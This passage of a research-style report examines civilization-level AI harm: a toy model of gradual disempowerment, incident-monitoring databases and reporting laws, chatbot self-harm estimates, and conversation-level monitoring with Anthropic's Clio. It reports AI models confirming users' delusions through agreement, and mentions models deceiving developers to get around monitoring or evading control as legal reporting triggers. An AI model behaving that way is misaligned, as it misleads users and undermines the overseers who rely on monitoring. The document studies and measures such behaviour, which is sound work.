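Gradual disempowerment mainly concerns *r*. If institutions made less effort to repair harm to people they no longer needed, *r* might drop from 0.10 to 0.09. They could then repair at most 0.0225 per period, so a society that had withstood damage of 0.024 for decades would start to fail, even though none of the harms had grown.

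These results all depend on the assumption that repair requires remaining capacity. If society instead always repaired a tenth of whatever was missing, so that repair was *r*(1 − *C*), capacity would settle at 0.76 with damage of 0.024 and at 0.74 with damage of 0.026. Doubling the damage would double the loss, and two harms together would cause a loss equal to the sum of their separate losses. Society would recover from any shock as long as damage stayed below 0.10.

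Real societies probably have some of both kinds of repair. After a flood, a town can get engineers and money from the rest of the country, even if little of its own capacity is left. A national government whose courts, tax offices and statistics deteriorate at once has to rely more on what still works. Nobody has measured *C*, *r* or *L* for any society, so we can't tell from the model which kind of repair matters more.

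A society stuck at 0.6, or even at 0.76, might already meet the working definition of civilization-level harm.

### Would people let this happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, include only feedback that makes matters worse. Many people fight back when a new technology threatens their livelihoods. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers whose jobs AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize.

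Jedlička also doubts that every country would decline in the same way. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, while China's government has tighter control over companies and public debate. Some countries might adopt AI quickly and others might restrict it, so a single worldwide slide into disempowerment seems unlikely.

Applied to the toy model, Jedlička's objection is to the assumption that damage stays constant as capacity falls. Suppose damage starts at 0.026, but people reduce it by 0.002 for every 0.1 of capacity lost below 0.6. Capacity would then settle at about 0.54 instead of falling to zero. Even a fairly weak response could prevent collapse, provided it came in time and kept growing as capacity fell.

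The objection is a good one, but it overstates what the two accounts leave out. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people wouldn't coordinate to stop the process because companies and countries that held back would lose out to competitors. They also expect AI to help governments predict and suppress protests.

The deeper disagreement is about whether resistance would still work, since a strike achieves little once AI can replace the strikers. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) supports this concern with a formal model in which institutions can keep protecting the weaker party only while the cost they impose on AI stays large compared with what AI can produce. Even the machine-breakers' protests had little lasting effect, although their economy depended heavily on human labour. History therefore gives good reason to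 expect people to resist AI, but much less reason to expect them to succeed.

Jedlička also does not claim that resistance would make the future safe. Conflict between people who depend on AI companies and people who have lost their jobs could turn violent and add to the damage. Jedlička accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them.

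### Societies have recovered before

Societies have survived plagues, depressions and world wars. West Germany and Japan had working governments and growing economies within a few years of their defeat in 1945. Even when civilizations collapsed, humanity survived and other civilizations took their place.

Kasirzadeh replies that the world is now much more connected, so a failure in one place can quickly affect everyone, as COVID-19 did. But these connections also help societies recover. Scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence within weeks, and several vaccines were in use within about a year. The pandemic is therefore evidence that shocks spread fast, but not that societies can no longer recover from them.

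West Germany and Japan both had a great deal of foreign help, whereas the toy model assumes that a society can rely only on its own remaining capacity. If outsiders repaired a further 0.005 per period, a society facing damage of 0.026 would settle at 0.7 instead of failing. Whether the harm would be global matters a great deal, because such help would be harder to find if AI weakened most countries at the same time.

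Kulveit and colleagues reply, more fundamentally, that every past economy, state and culture depended on people, so any that failed to meet basic human needs eventually broke down. That dependence limited how bad things could get. If AI removed it, we could learn little from past recoveries about what would happen next.

This is a reasonable argument about a future in which AI does nearly all the work. It is much weaker for the next few years, when institutions will still need millions of people and the historical record remains relevant. But that record may be too encouraging. Jedlička warns of survivorship bias, which here means judging the odds only from cases that turned out well, and adds that AI could disrupt societies in ways they have never experienced.

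### Can it happen if AI does what people want?

Another objection, from the rough online notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't pursue what people want, or leave power with a small group instead of taking it from everyone. Wages might disappear, but people who own shares would still receive income, and governments could tax AI's earnings at more than 50%. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. The critic thinks everyone could lose power even if AI is aligned, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

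One reply is that owning something on paper doesn't guarantee control over it. Shares have value only while the state enforces property rights, so people without wages would depend on the state even more. Formal authority can also become ceremonial. The British government still acts in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in what it does.

The example of the English monarchy also supports the critics, because people with power to lose tend to notice and fight back. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament, which had him executed, and James II lost the throne in a revolution.

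Even if the critic is right, lasting rule by a few owners and officials would still be civilization-level harm. The objection therefore weakens the claim that all humanity would lose control more than the claim that most people would.

The same critic argues that society can deal with a slow problem as it emerges, when people understand it better and have more capable AI to help. In the toy model, this corresponds to AI strengthening repair. If *r* rose from 0.10 to 0.11, a society with damage of 0.026 would settle at about 0.62 instead of failing.

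The model also partly supports the idea that there would be time to act. With damage at 0.026 and *r* at its original value, capacity takes more than 150 periods to fall from 0.6 to 0.4. Until then, reducing damage to 0.024 is enough for capacity to return to 0.6. But the longer people wait after that, the further they have to reduce damage. Once capacity has fallen to 0.3, it will recover only if damage drops below 0.021.

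Acting late may also be difficult. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organization can have the legal right and technical ability to switch off an AI system, yet keep it running because it has no workable alternative. A hospital that relied on AI to schedule operations, for example, might no longer employ anyone who could do it by hand. Independent backup systems, staff who keep their skills and a tested plan for switching over would make it easier to turn the AI off.

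### A theory that is hard to refute

A theory that predicts decades of almost invisible decline is hard to test, because seeing no decline would also seem to fit it. In the toy model, a society that will eventually fail has a capacity of 0.58 after ten periods, while one that will survive has a capacity of 0.60. No existing measure of a society's health is precise enough to tell the two apart.

Kasirzadeh considers a related complaint, that the accumulative hypothesis is too complex for anyone to track. Kasirzadeh replies that real societies are complex too, and that researchers should monitor critical thresholds and simulate how disruptions interact. This research programme is sensible, but it doesn't yet answer the complaint, because Kasirzadeh doesn't say where the thresholds are or which early signs would show that a society was approaching one. It is therefore unclear what evidence would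 count against the hypothesis.

Gradual disempowerment is easier to test. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring labour's share of national income, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much popular culture people still create, and how complicated laws have become. These metrics would measure how much AI has taken over, but people can delegate a task without losing influence over the result, as they do when they hire an accountant. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to separate useful help from harmful displacement.

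A better test would compare how much institutions need people with how well they respond to people's needs. If the theory is right, governments and businesses should become less responsive as they automate, and the drop should generally be largest in those that automate most. If several countries automated most of their work and their governments still did what voters wanted twenty years later, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

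Researchers could test the polycrisis model much sooner on a smaller scale. Suppose a cyberattack disables the offices of some city governments but not others, and similar false rumours later spread in all of them. If the attacked cities took longer to correct the rumours than otherwise similar cities did, this would support Bales's claim that one harm makes another worse. If they corrected the rumours just as quickly, the harms may only add up.

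## How incident monitoring works and what it misses

Most public data on harm from AI comes from incident monitoring, which means collecting, classifying and counting reports of separate incidents. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine became safer partly by doing this. The method works best when harm has a clear beginning and somebody notices it.

### From an event to a number

Suppose an AI assistant tells people in one city that the polls close at 9 p.m., when they close at 8. Thousands of people see the wrong time, 200 arrive too late to vote, and journalists interview 30 of them.

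The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that might pick up the story. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". About 1,000 events a day concern AI. One language model removes events that seem irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common answer becomes the event's label. If two of three articles said only that voters might have missed the deadline, the monitor would list the event as a hazard, even though 200 people had lost their vote.

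Another model uses three articles from high-ranking outlets to write a summary and record details such as the country and the severity of the harm. The software then looks for similar entries and either merges the event with one of them or creates a new entry. According to the OECD, the process produces between 10 and 30 entries a day. The polling mistake would count as one entry whether 30 or 3,000 people lost their vote because of it.

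The OECD's incident monitor could count one event twice. It collects articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD warns that it is likely to treat later articles as separate events. Coverage of an official inquiry six months later could therefore appear as a new incident.

The AI Incident Database, a well-known independent collection, relies more on people. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide what to publish. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, note that most of its top contributors come from civil society, so it probably contains little of what AI companies know. When Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to count the harms in the database's entries for *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, they found that some entries described a single injury and others described hundreds.

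Both collections depend on news reports, which the AI Incident Database describes as a central but imperfect source. News reports favour sudden, dramatic events and stories in English, and they neglect chronic or widely spread harm. Journalists' interest in AI also changes over time. The OECD notes on the monitor's website that incidents have recently received more media attention but make up a smaller share of all AI news, so the same data can be used to argue that the danger is growing or that it is shrinking.

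A theme's share of coverage can also mislead, because it can fall while the number of stories about that theme rises. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. If stories about child safety rose from 10 to 15 a month while all incident stories rose from 100 to 200, the theme's share would fall from 10% to 7.5%.

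### What the OECD counts as an incident

The monitor uses the definitions in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's physical or mental health, critical infrastructure, human rights and certain other legal rights, property, communities or the environment.

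A serious incident kills someone or does serious harm of one of these kinds. Disruption to infrastructure must also be irreversible to count. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to an incident, and the term includes near misses.

These definitions cover more harm to society than the word "incident" suggests. Disinformation can count as a breach of fundamental rights. Some countries classify elections as critical infrastructure, so damage to an election counts there as disruption of that infrastructure, and elsewhere as harm to communities. Perset and Aranda also list the political system, the rule of law and the social fabric among the public interests that AI might harm. They chose the words "series of events" partly so that small incidents could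 together count as a serious one, and they accept that a disaster may last a long time.

The definitions are therefore broad enough to cover some slow harm. For example, a ten-year court backlog that AI had helped to cause could count as an AI disaster. The OECD monitor would still be unlikely to find it, because the monitor searches for news about specific events, and an article about slow courts might not mention AI.

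### When companies have to report

Most entries in these databases exist because a journalist or volunteer chose to write about an incident. A few laws require AI companies to report incidents.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers of frontier models, which these laws define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's and Illinois's reporting rules take effect on 1 January 2027. The texts from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* all set the same threshold for catastrophic risk. A model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". In that incident, the model must also do at least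 one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The catastrophic thresholds therefore require a single incident. A lawyer could argue that the phrase applies only to property damage, which it directly follows. But the list of dangerous behaviour is attached to the same phrase, so on that reading a model could cross the threshold for deaths without doing anything on the list. It is hard to believe the legislators intended that.

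These laws would not cover a decade of slightly wrong answers from AI assistants, even if those answers cost the economy $100 billion. The harm would not come from a single incident, and giving wrong answers is not on the list.

Developers must also report some events below the catastrophic thresholds. They must report theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), tampering with those weights, or loss of control over a model if anyone dies or is injured as a result. They may also have to report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

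California gives developers 15 days to report an incident. New York allows 72 hours, as does one version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three shorten the limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reports must include the date of the incident, which would be hard to give for a gradual decline in what voters know.

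The public will learn little from these reports, because all three states exempt them from public-records requests. The states plan to publish or pass on only anonymized yearly summaries, and New York's first is due in 2028.

The EU's AI Act is broader. It requires reports about serious incidents from companies that provide high-risk AI systems, and from developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. Perset and Aranda reproduce the definition that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

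- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU's definition of an incident sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage, so one death is enough. However, it leaves out harm to communities, the category in which the OECD includes damage to elections in some countries. The AI Act's separate definition of systemic risk can cover slow harm, but a company has to report only when it can identify an incident or malfunction.

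### What slow harm lacks

The polling mistake is the kind of harm a reporting system can record easily. One assistant caused it on a particular day, and a journalist could find the people affected. The voters noticed, and losing a vote is serious enough to make the news.

Incident monitoring would miss the harm if AI assistants gradually left the average person wrong about one more question in fifty. The change would have no date, and nobody could identify its victims, since a patient whose doctor made a slightly worse decision couldn't trace it to something the doctor once read. Several companies' models would contribute, along with television and social media, so no single system would be responsible. People who hold a false belief think it is true, so they have no reason to complain. And one wrong answer about tenancy law is too trivial for a newspaper or a regulator.

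Reporting systems can often work when one of these elements is missing. For example, doctors report suspected side effects without knowing whether a drug caused them, because a regulator can compare reports from many patients. A slow decline in shared beliefs is harder to report because all of these elements are missing.

A court backlog is an intermediate case. People waiting for a hearing know they are waiting, and a two-year delay is plainly serious. But the delay has no obvious starting date, and the people waiting can't tell how many of the cases ahead of them exist because of AI. The courts would receive plenty of complaints, but none would look like a report about AI.

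A lack of incident reports is weak evidence that slow harm isn't happening. If an incident database had no entries about AI and court delays, that could be because AI doesn't affect delays or because nobody has connected the two.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Even when an incident is reported, someone has to decide whether it deserves an urgent response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines how well such decisions work. It applies eight criteria, drawn from AI laws and from fields such as public health and finance, to ten incidents.

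An assessor first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is within the framework's scope. Some events, such as a model helping with a biological weapon, require immediate action even if nobody has been hurt yet. For the others, the assessor checks whether earlier incidents had the same root cause and, if so, judges them together. The assessor also considers the type and severity of harm, its spread to other countries, whether it is irreversible there, and whether the incident was a near miss.

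The framework escalated five of the ten incidents, issued an alert for two and discarded three. It worked well for sudden events with a clear cause, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code. The framework discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

Two of the escalated cases were made up of many small harms. In one, users of the chatbot Grok created sexualized images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. In the other, OpenAI disclosed that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of serious mental distress. A single image or conversation would not have met the criteria, so these cases qualified only because the framework allows incidents to be assessed as a group.

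California's law has no rule for adding incidents together, and the EU's AI Act recognizes that harm can spread widely but doesn't explain how to detect a pattern. EU rules for the financial sector, by contrast, require firms to combine computer failures that have the same root cause, so ten small failures can count as one large one.

Even with incidents grouped, the decision by Gomez and colleagues to escalate must have depended partly on judgment. The top two levels of their severity scale, "severe" and "catastrophic", have the same names as those in the Delphi study. Neither the images nor the mental distress reached "severe" in any one category. Both scored one level lower in several categories, but the scale had no way to combine scores across categories. Gomez and colleagues still placed the images, taken together, in the top two levels.

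The definitions were weakest for large-scale manipulation and psychological harm. Emotional dependence and loss of dignity, for instance, don't match the scale's descriptions of harm. Assessors can't score an undefined harm, so they can't determine whether it has crossed a threshold. Even when the threshold is well chosen, they also need data to check it.

Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for continuing harms that are individually mild but affect large populations and have no clear start or end. Such harms would constantly trigger a rule that demands action whenever they are present, and would never trigger one that requires a distinct event.

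The study tested only ten cases, and other assessors might have judged some of them differently. It also mainly tested the researchers' own framework, so it is better evidence of gaps in the design of reporting rules than of how often regulators miss something important.

### Chatbots and self-harm

A rising number of incident reports can mean that AI is becoming more harmful, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention. In simple terms, the number of recorded harms is

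exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms that get reported

Suppose use of a product triples, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and journalists report twice as large a share of the harmful cases. The number of reported incidents triples, since 3 × ½ × 2 = 3, even though each use is safer.

Mengesha and colleagues designed a method for separating these factors. An analyst starts with a question in a fixed format called SORT, which names a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe. For self-harm, they asked in how many conversations each year a US user seeks support from an AI chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or behaviour, or fails to discourage them.

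The question's wording determines what the answer can show. Here the subjects are conversations and the risk event is a poor response, whether or not the user was harmed. A question about teenagers who injured themselves would have a very different answer.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. The analyst prefers a direct measurement, then a combination of partial sources, then experts' estimates. If the experts can't agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

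Incident databases provide a minimum figure for harm, but that figure is very unstable. In the OECD monitor, researchers found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, most of which were duplicates or general articles about the dangers of chatbots. After they removed these, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated that the 2024 entries described two harms and the 2025 entries described between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of that increase came from two broad entries, one based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Depending on the database and the counting method, recorded harm tripled, grew almost tenfold or grew several thousandfold.

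For a better estimate, Mengesha and colleagues combined several published figures:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, of whom about 18% were in the United States. After adjusting for ChatGPT's share of web traffic, they estimated that US users of all chatbots rose from 34 million to 243 million a week.
2. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Assuming that this rate was constant and applied to every chatbot, there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
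3. From OpenAI's tests of its models, they inferred that 60% of responses were poor until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Applied to all chatbots, this gives about 2.4 million poor responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual cases in the cleaned OECD entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
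| Conversations with a poor response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with a poor response (harm per exposure) | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

The method classifies this trend as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is rising while harm per exposure falls. A trend is "escalating" if both rise, "receding" if both fall, and "concentrating" if exposure falls while harm per exposure rises.

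"Mitigating" is an awkward name for a year with 1.6 million more poor responses than the year before. The researchers warn that the label does not measure the total amount of harm, but it does help in choosing a remedy. When harm grows because more people use a product, making each response slightly safer may not reduce the total.

### How reliable is the estimate?

The classification depends mostly on OpenAI's tests of its own models, which measured the share of poor responses in especially challenging conversations. The harm figure is the number of conversations multiplied by that share, so an error in the share also changes the rate. An error in the number of users largely cancels out of the rate because it changes harm and exposure by similar proportions. The totals may be too high if ordinary conversations are easier to handle than the ones tested.

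OpenAI's results may also not apply to other chatbots, particularly the companion characters popular with teenagers. But even if other companies' chatbots had not improved at all and still gave poor responses 60% of the time, the overall share for 2025 would be roughly 45% when recalculated. That is still lower than in 2024, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than its size.

The researchers also ran a simulation in which the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of about two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. It gave a 58.6% chance that the trend was mitigating and a 9.8% chance that it was escalating. In the remaining 31.6% of cases, at least one trend was too flat to classify. The simulation varied harm and exposure independently, although they share many errors, so it may overstate the uncertainty about the rate.

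Yearly totals don't show a large change during 2025. The same assumptions imply about 31,000 poor responses a week in January 2024, perhaps 150,000 in July 2025 and 29,000 in December 2025. If they are right, the weekly number was close to its January 2024 level by the end of 2025, even though there were seven times as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

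The difference between three recorded cases and 4 million poor responses shows that a database of news stories contains almost no information about how often chatbots handle such conversations badly. It doesn't mean that the databases missed millions of injuries, because a poor response may do no harm, and nobody knows how many of these did.

Poor responses about self-harm can be devastating for individuals and families, but they have not been shown to damage a whole society's capacities. An analyst could use the same method to study something closer to civilization-level harm, such as by looking at conversations in which voters ask how an election works and counting how many contain a false answer each year. This would measure errors more reliably than news reports do, but it would not show what voters came to believe.

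Deliberate harm is harder to study this way. The researchers could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks often go unreported. Without knowing how many attacks are attempted, nobody can tell whether they are succeeding more often or just becoming more common.

### What incident monitoring does well

A single well-documented incident can prove that a type of harm is possible and show how it happened. If someone reports that an AI assistant gave the wrong closing time for the polls, the company can correct it the same day and other companies can check their own assistants, even if no one knows how common the mistake is.

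Wei and Heim reviewed nine industries with established reporting systems, including aviation, medicine and nuclear power. One study they cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Bird strikes are well suited to incident reporting because each one happens at a definite moment, to a particular aircraft, with trained staff on hand to report it.

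These industries also learn from near misses, which are usually more common than disasters and leave witnesses who can explain what went wrong. Incident reporting is a sensible approach to the harms the three US state laws target, such as a model that helps with a weapon or escapes its developer's control. Its main weakness there is that most of the legal triggers require somebody to be hurt first. International health rules avoid this for the most dangerous diseases. A country must report even a single case of smallpox.

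### What reform could and could not fix

Several improvements would require few resources. Database operators could merge duplicates and record how many people each incident affected. Laws could require companies to report near misses and to combine incidents with the same cause. Regulators could also collect figures on how many people use each AI system, so that analysts need not infer exposure from web traffic. New York may be able to do this without passing another law, because the existing one lets the new oversight office consider further reporting requirements.

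Incident monitoring could also accept reports from more people. The US aviation regulator has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians. Wei and Heim caution that one system can rarely be used both to learn from incidents and to punish companies, because people report fewer of their own mistakes when they expect a fine. Governments may need a confidential system for learning and a separate one for complaints.

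Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring standing conditions the way banks monitor fraud. Banks expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI companies would first have to agree on how to define each harm. They would then measure it continuously and report any abnormal change.

Whether a monitoring rule catches slow harm can depend on its baseline. Suppose a company must raise the alarm when the rate of some harm is more than 10% higher than in the previous year. If the rate rises by 8% every year, it will roughly double in nine years without triggering the alarm. A comparison with a fixed starting year would catch the increase in the second year, but it would not show whether the starting level was already too high.

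Removing the words "single incident" from the state laws would allow many small harms to count towards the threshold, but it would not help anyone find them. AI companies can see conversations but usually not what people do afterwards, and the courts, hospitals and election offices that see the consequences don't see the conversations, so even with a duty to report, neither side would usually know enough to connect the two.

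Sharing data among AI companies would not be enough either. Gomez and colleagues examined ten cases, including a Russian-linked network of more than 280 websites that planted false stories where AI models would learn from them. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors pieced together the evidence of that campaign. Gomez and colleagues concluded that even complete access to every developer's data would not have exposed it.

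## Monitoring whole streams of AI conversations

Unlike incident databases, AI companies' records include conversations that nobody thought worth reporting. Stream-level monitoring measures patterns and trends across those records. If an assistant gave a million people the same wrong answer about postal votes, perhaps no one would complain, but the company could find and count those answers in its own data.

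Companies can't have staff read every conversation, because there are far too many and people tell assistants about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Some companies therefore use language models to read the conversations and give analysts only counts and summaries.

### How Clio works

The best-documented tool of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant, Claude. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Suppose a user with a broken hip asks how to vote by post in Leeds.

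1. Clio draws a random sample of conversations, such as 100,000 from the past week.
2. A language model labels each conversation by answering a fixed question, such as what the user wants. It has instructions to omit private details, so the label here might be "asks how to vote by post". Ordinary software adds simpler labels, such as the number of messages.
3. Clio converts each label into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups labels with similar numbers. Questions about postal votes from many different people end up in one cluster.
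4. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts. A model writes a title and a short summary for each of the others, again leaving out private details.
5. A model checks the finished summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

An analyst would see the size of a cluster about postal voting, but no mention of Leeds or a broken hip. Because Clio builds its clusters from the conversations themselves, it can also reveal uses that nobody thought to look for.

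Analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. To test its accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues gave it almost 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, is less reliable at judging behaviour than at identifying topics. In the appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic warns that the tool's published accuracy figures cover only topics. If researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will find a problem in every one, however minor. The summaries can also exaggerate, for example by describing ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic advises researchers to use clusters to learn what kinds of problem occur, and a separate classifier with fixed categories to count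 them.

Even so, Clio has found harm that no incident report would have captured. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but they were all part of a spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Anthropic also used Clio to look for misuse before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity the company removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid.

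These safety investigations have weaker privacy protections. They skip the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check. A few authorized staff can also trace the results to individual accounts, which Anthropic had to do to remove the spammers.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to study how conversations with Claude might undermine people's judgment. It measured disempowerment potential, which is a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, whether or not it did so.

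They illustrate the three kinds of distortion with a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might persuade the person that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts a belief about reality. It might pressure someone who cares deeply about nature into putting economic growth first, which distorts a value judgment. Or it might draft a public comment that the person sends even though it misstates their position, which distorts an action.

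The researchers examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first filtered out conversations where distortion was barely relevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. The table combines the paper's definitions with rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

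| Kind of potential | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

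If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion at the rate found. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about society and culture, but in less than 1% of those about software.

Claude caused reality distortion more often by agreeing with what users already believed than by inventing facts, which was seldom the cause. Some users, for instance, believed they were prophets, or that relatives and government agencies were conspiring to stalk them. Users usually asked Claude to confirm their beliefs and then built on its confirmation. In the action category, many asked Claude to write complete messages to partners or relatives and seemed to send them unchanged.

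These rates are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. If a person rated a conversation moderate, a model rating of mild, moderate or severe would count as a match. The initial filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues instead looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

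The increase came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it unfolded over several months, so the new models were probably not the only cause. Risky topics also became more common, but that doesn't explain the whole increase, because the rate rose within those topics too. The mix of people giving feedback may have changed, or they may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models may also have made fewer basic mistakes, so other kinds of conversation made up a larger share of the feedback. The data isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

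### Why approval ratings can't serve as an alarm

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and this was true of all three kinds. A company that watched only its approval ratings could therefore mistake a growing problem for an improvement.

Suppose users approve of 80% of ordinary conversations and 90% of those with disempowerment potential. If the second group grew from 5% to 10% of all rated conversations, overall approval would rise from 80.5% to 81%.

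Ratings fell below average when a conversation contained signs that a user had acted on Claude's advice or moral judgments and regretted it. But users who adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated their conversations highly. Ratings are therefore worst at detecting false beliefs, because people can't mark down an answer for misleading them unless they know it did.

Companies also use people's preferences to train their models, which could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like. They gave Claude 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, and used the preference model to select the best of up to 32 responses to each. The selected responses were about as disempowering as ones picked at random. This suggests that training with such a model would neither worsen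 the problem much nor correct it.

### Why potential is not proof of harm

A conversation contains little evidence of what a person truly values or does afterward. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message to a sister may send it and be glad, rewrite it, or never send it, and the conversation could look the same in all three cases.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for "actualized" disempowerment, in which users' own words suggested they had adopted a false belief or regretted an action. They found signs of actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, or roughly one in ten of those with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. They found signs of actualized action distortion in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly one in fifty of those with moderate or severe action distortion potential.

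The true figures could be higher, because people who regret a message may never return to tell Claude about it. But even the counted cases are inferred from what users wrote, which Anthropic describes as reasonable but unconfirmed evidence.

Connecting the findings to civilization-level harm would take more evidence. If one user wrongly believes that a neighbour is spying on them and another that their boss is in love with them, both may suffer badly, but they don't share a false belief that could affect an election. The study would bear more directly on a whole society if many of the distortions concerned public affairs and pointed the same way, or if people in general were losing the habit of judging for themselves. Sharma and colleagues did not measure either.

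### Detecting risky behaviour by the AI

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft examine only the AI's side of the conversation, looking for eight behaviours that could contribute to psychological harm. They don't guess what happened to the user.

In four of the behaviours, the AI presents itself as human by claiming to have consciousness, human experiences, a physical body or emotions. In the others, it encourages attachment by appealing to its own needs, presents itself as a replacement for human relationships, promises unconditional agreement, or helps the user violate someone else's privacy.

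The detector has two stages. First, a simple statistical model examines the embedding of every response and flags suspicious ones. The researchers set it to catch at least 90% of real cases in their development data, even though this produced many false alarms. A large language model then classifies each flagged response three times, and the majority result is used. In a sample from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI, this reduced the large model's work by 97% compared with having it check every response.

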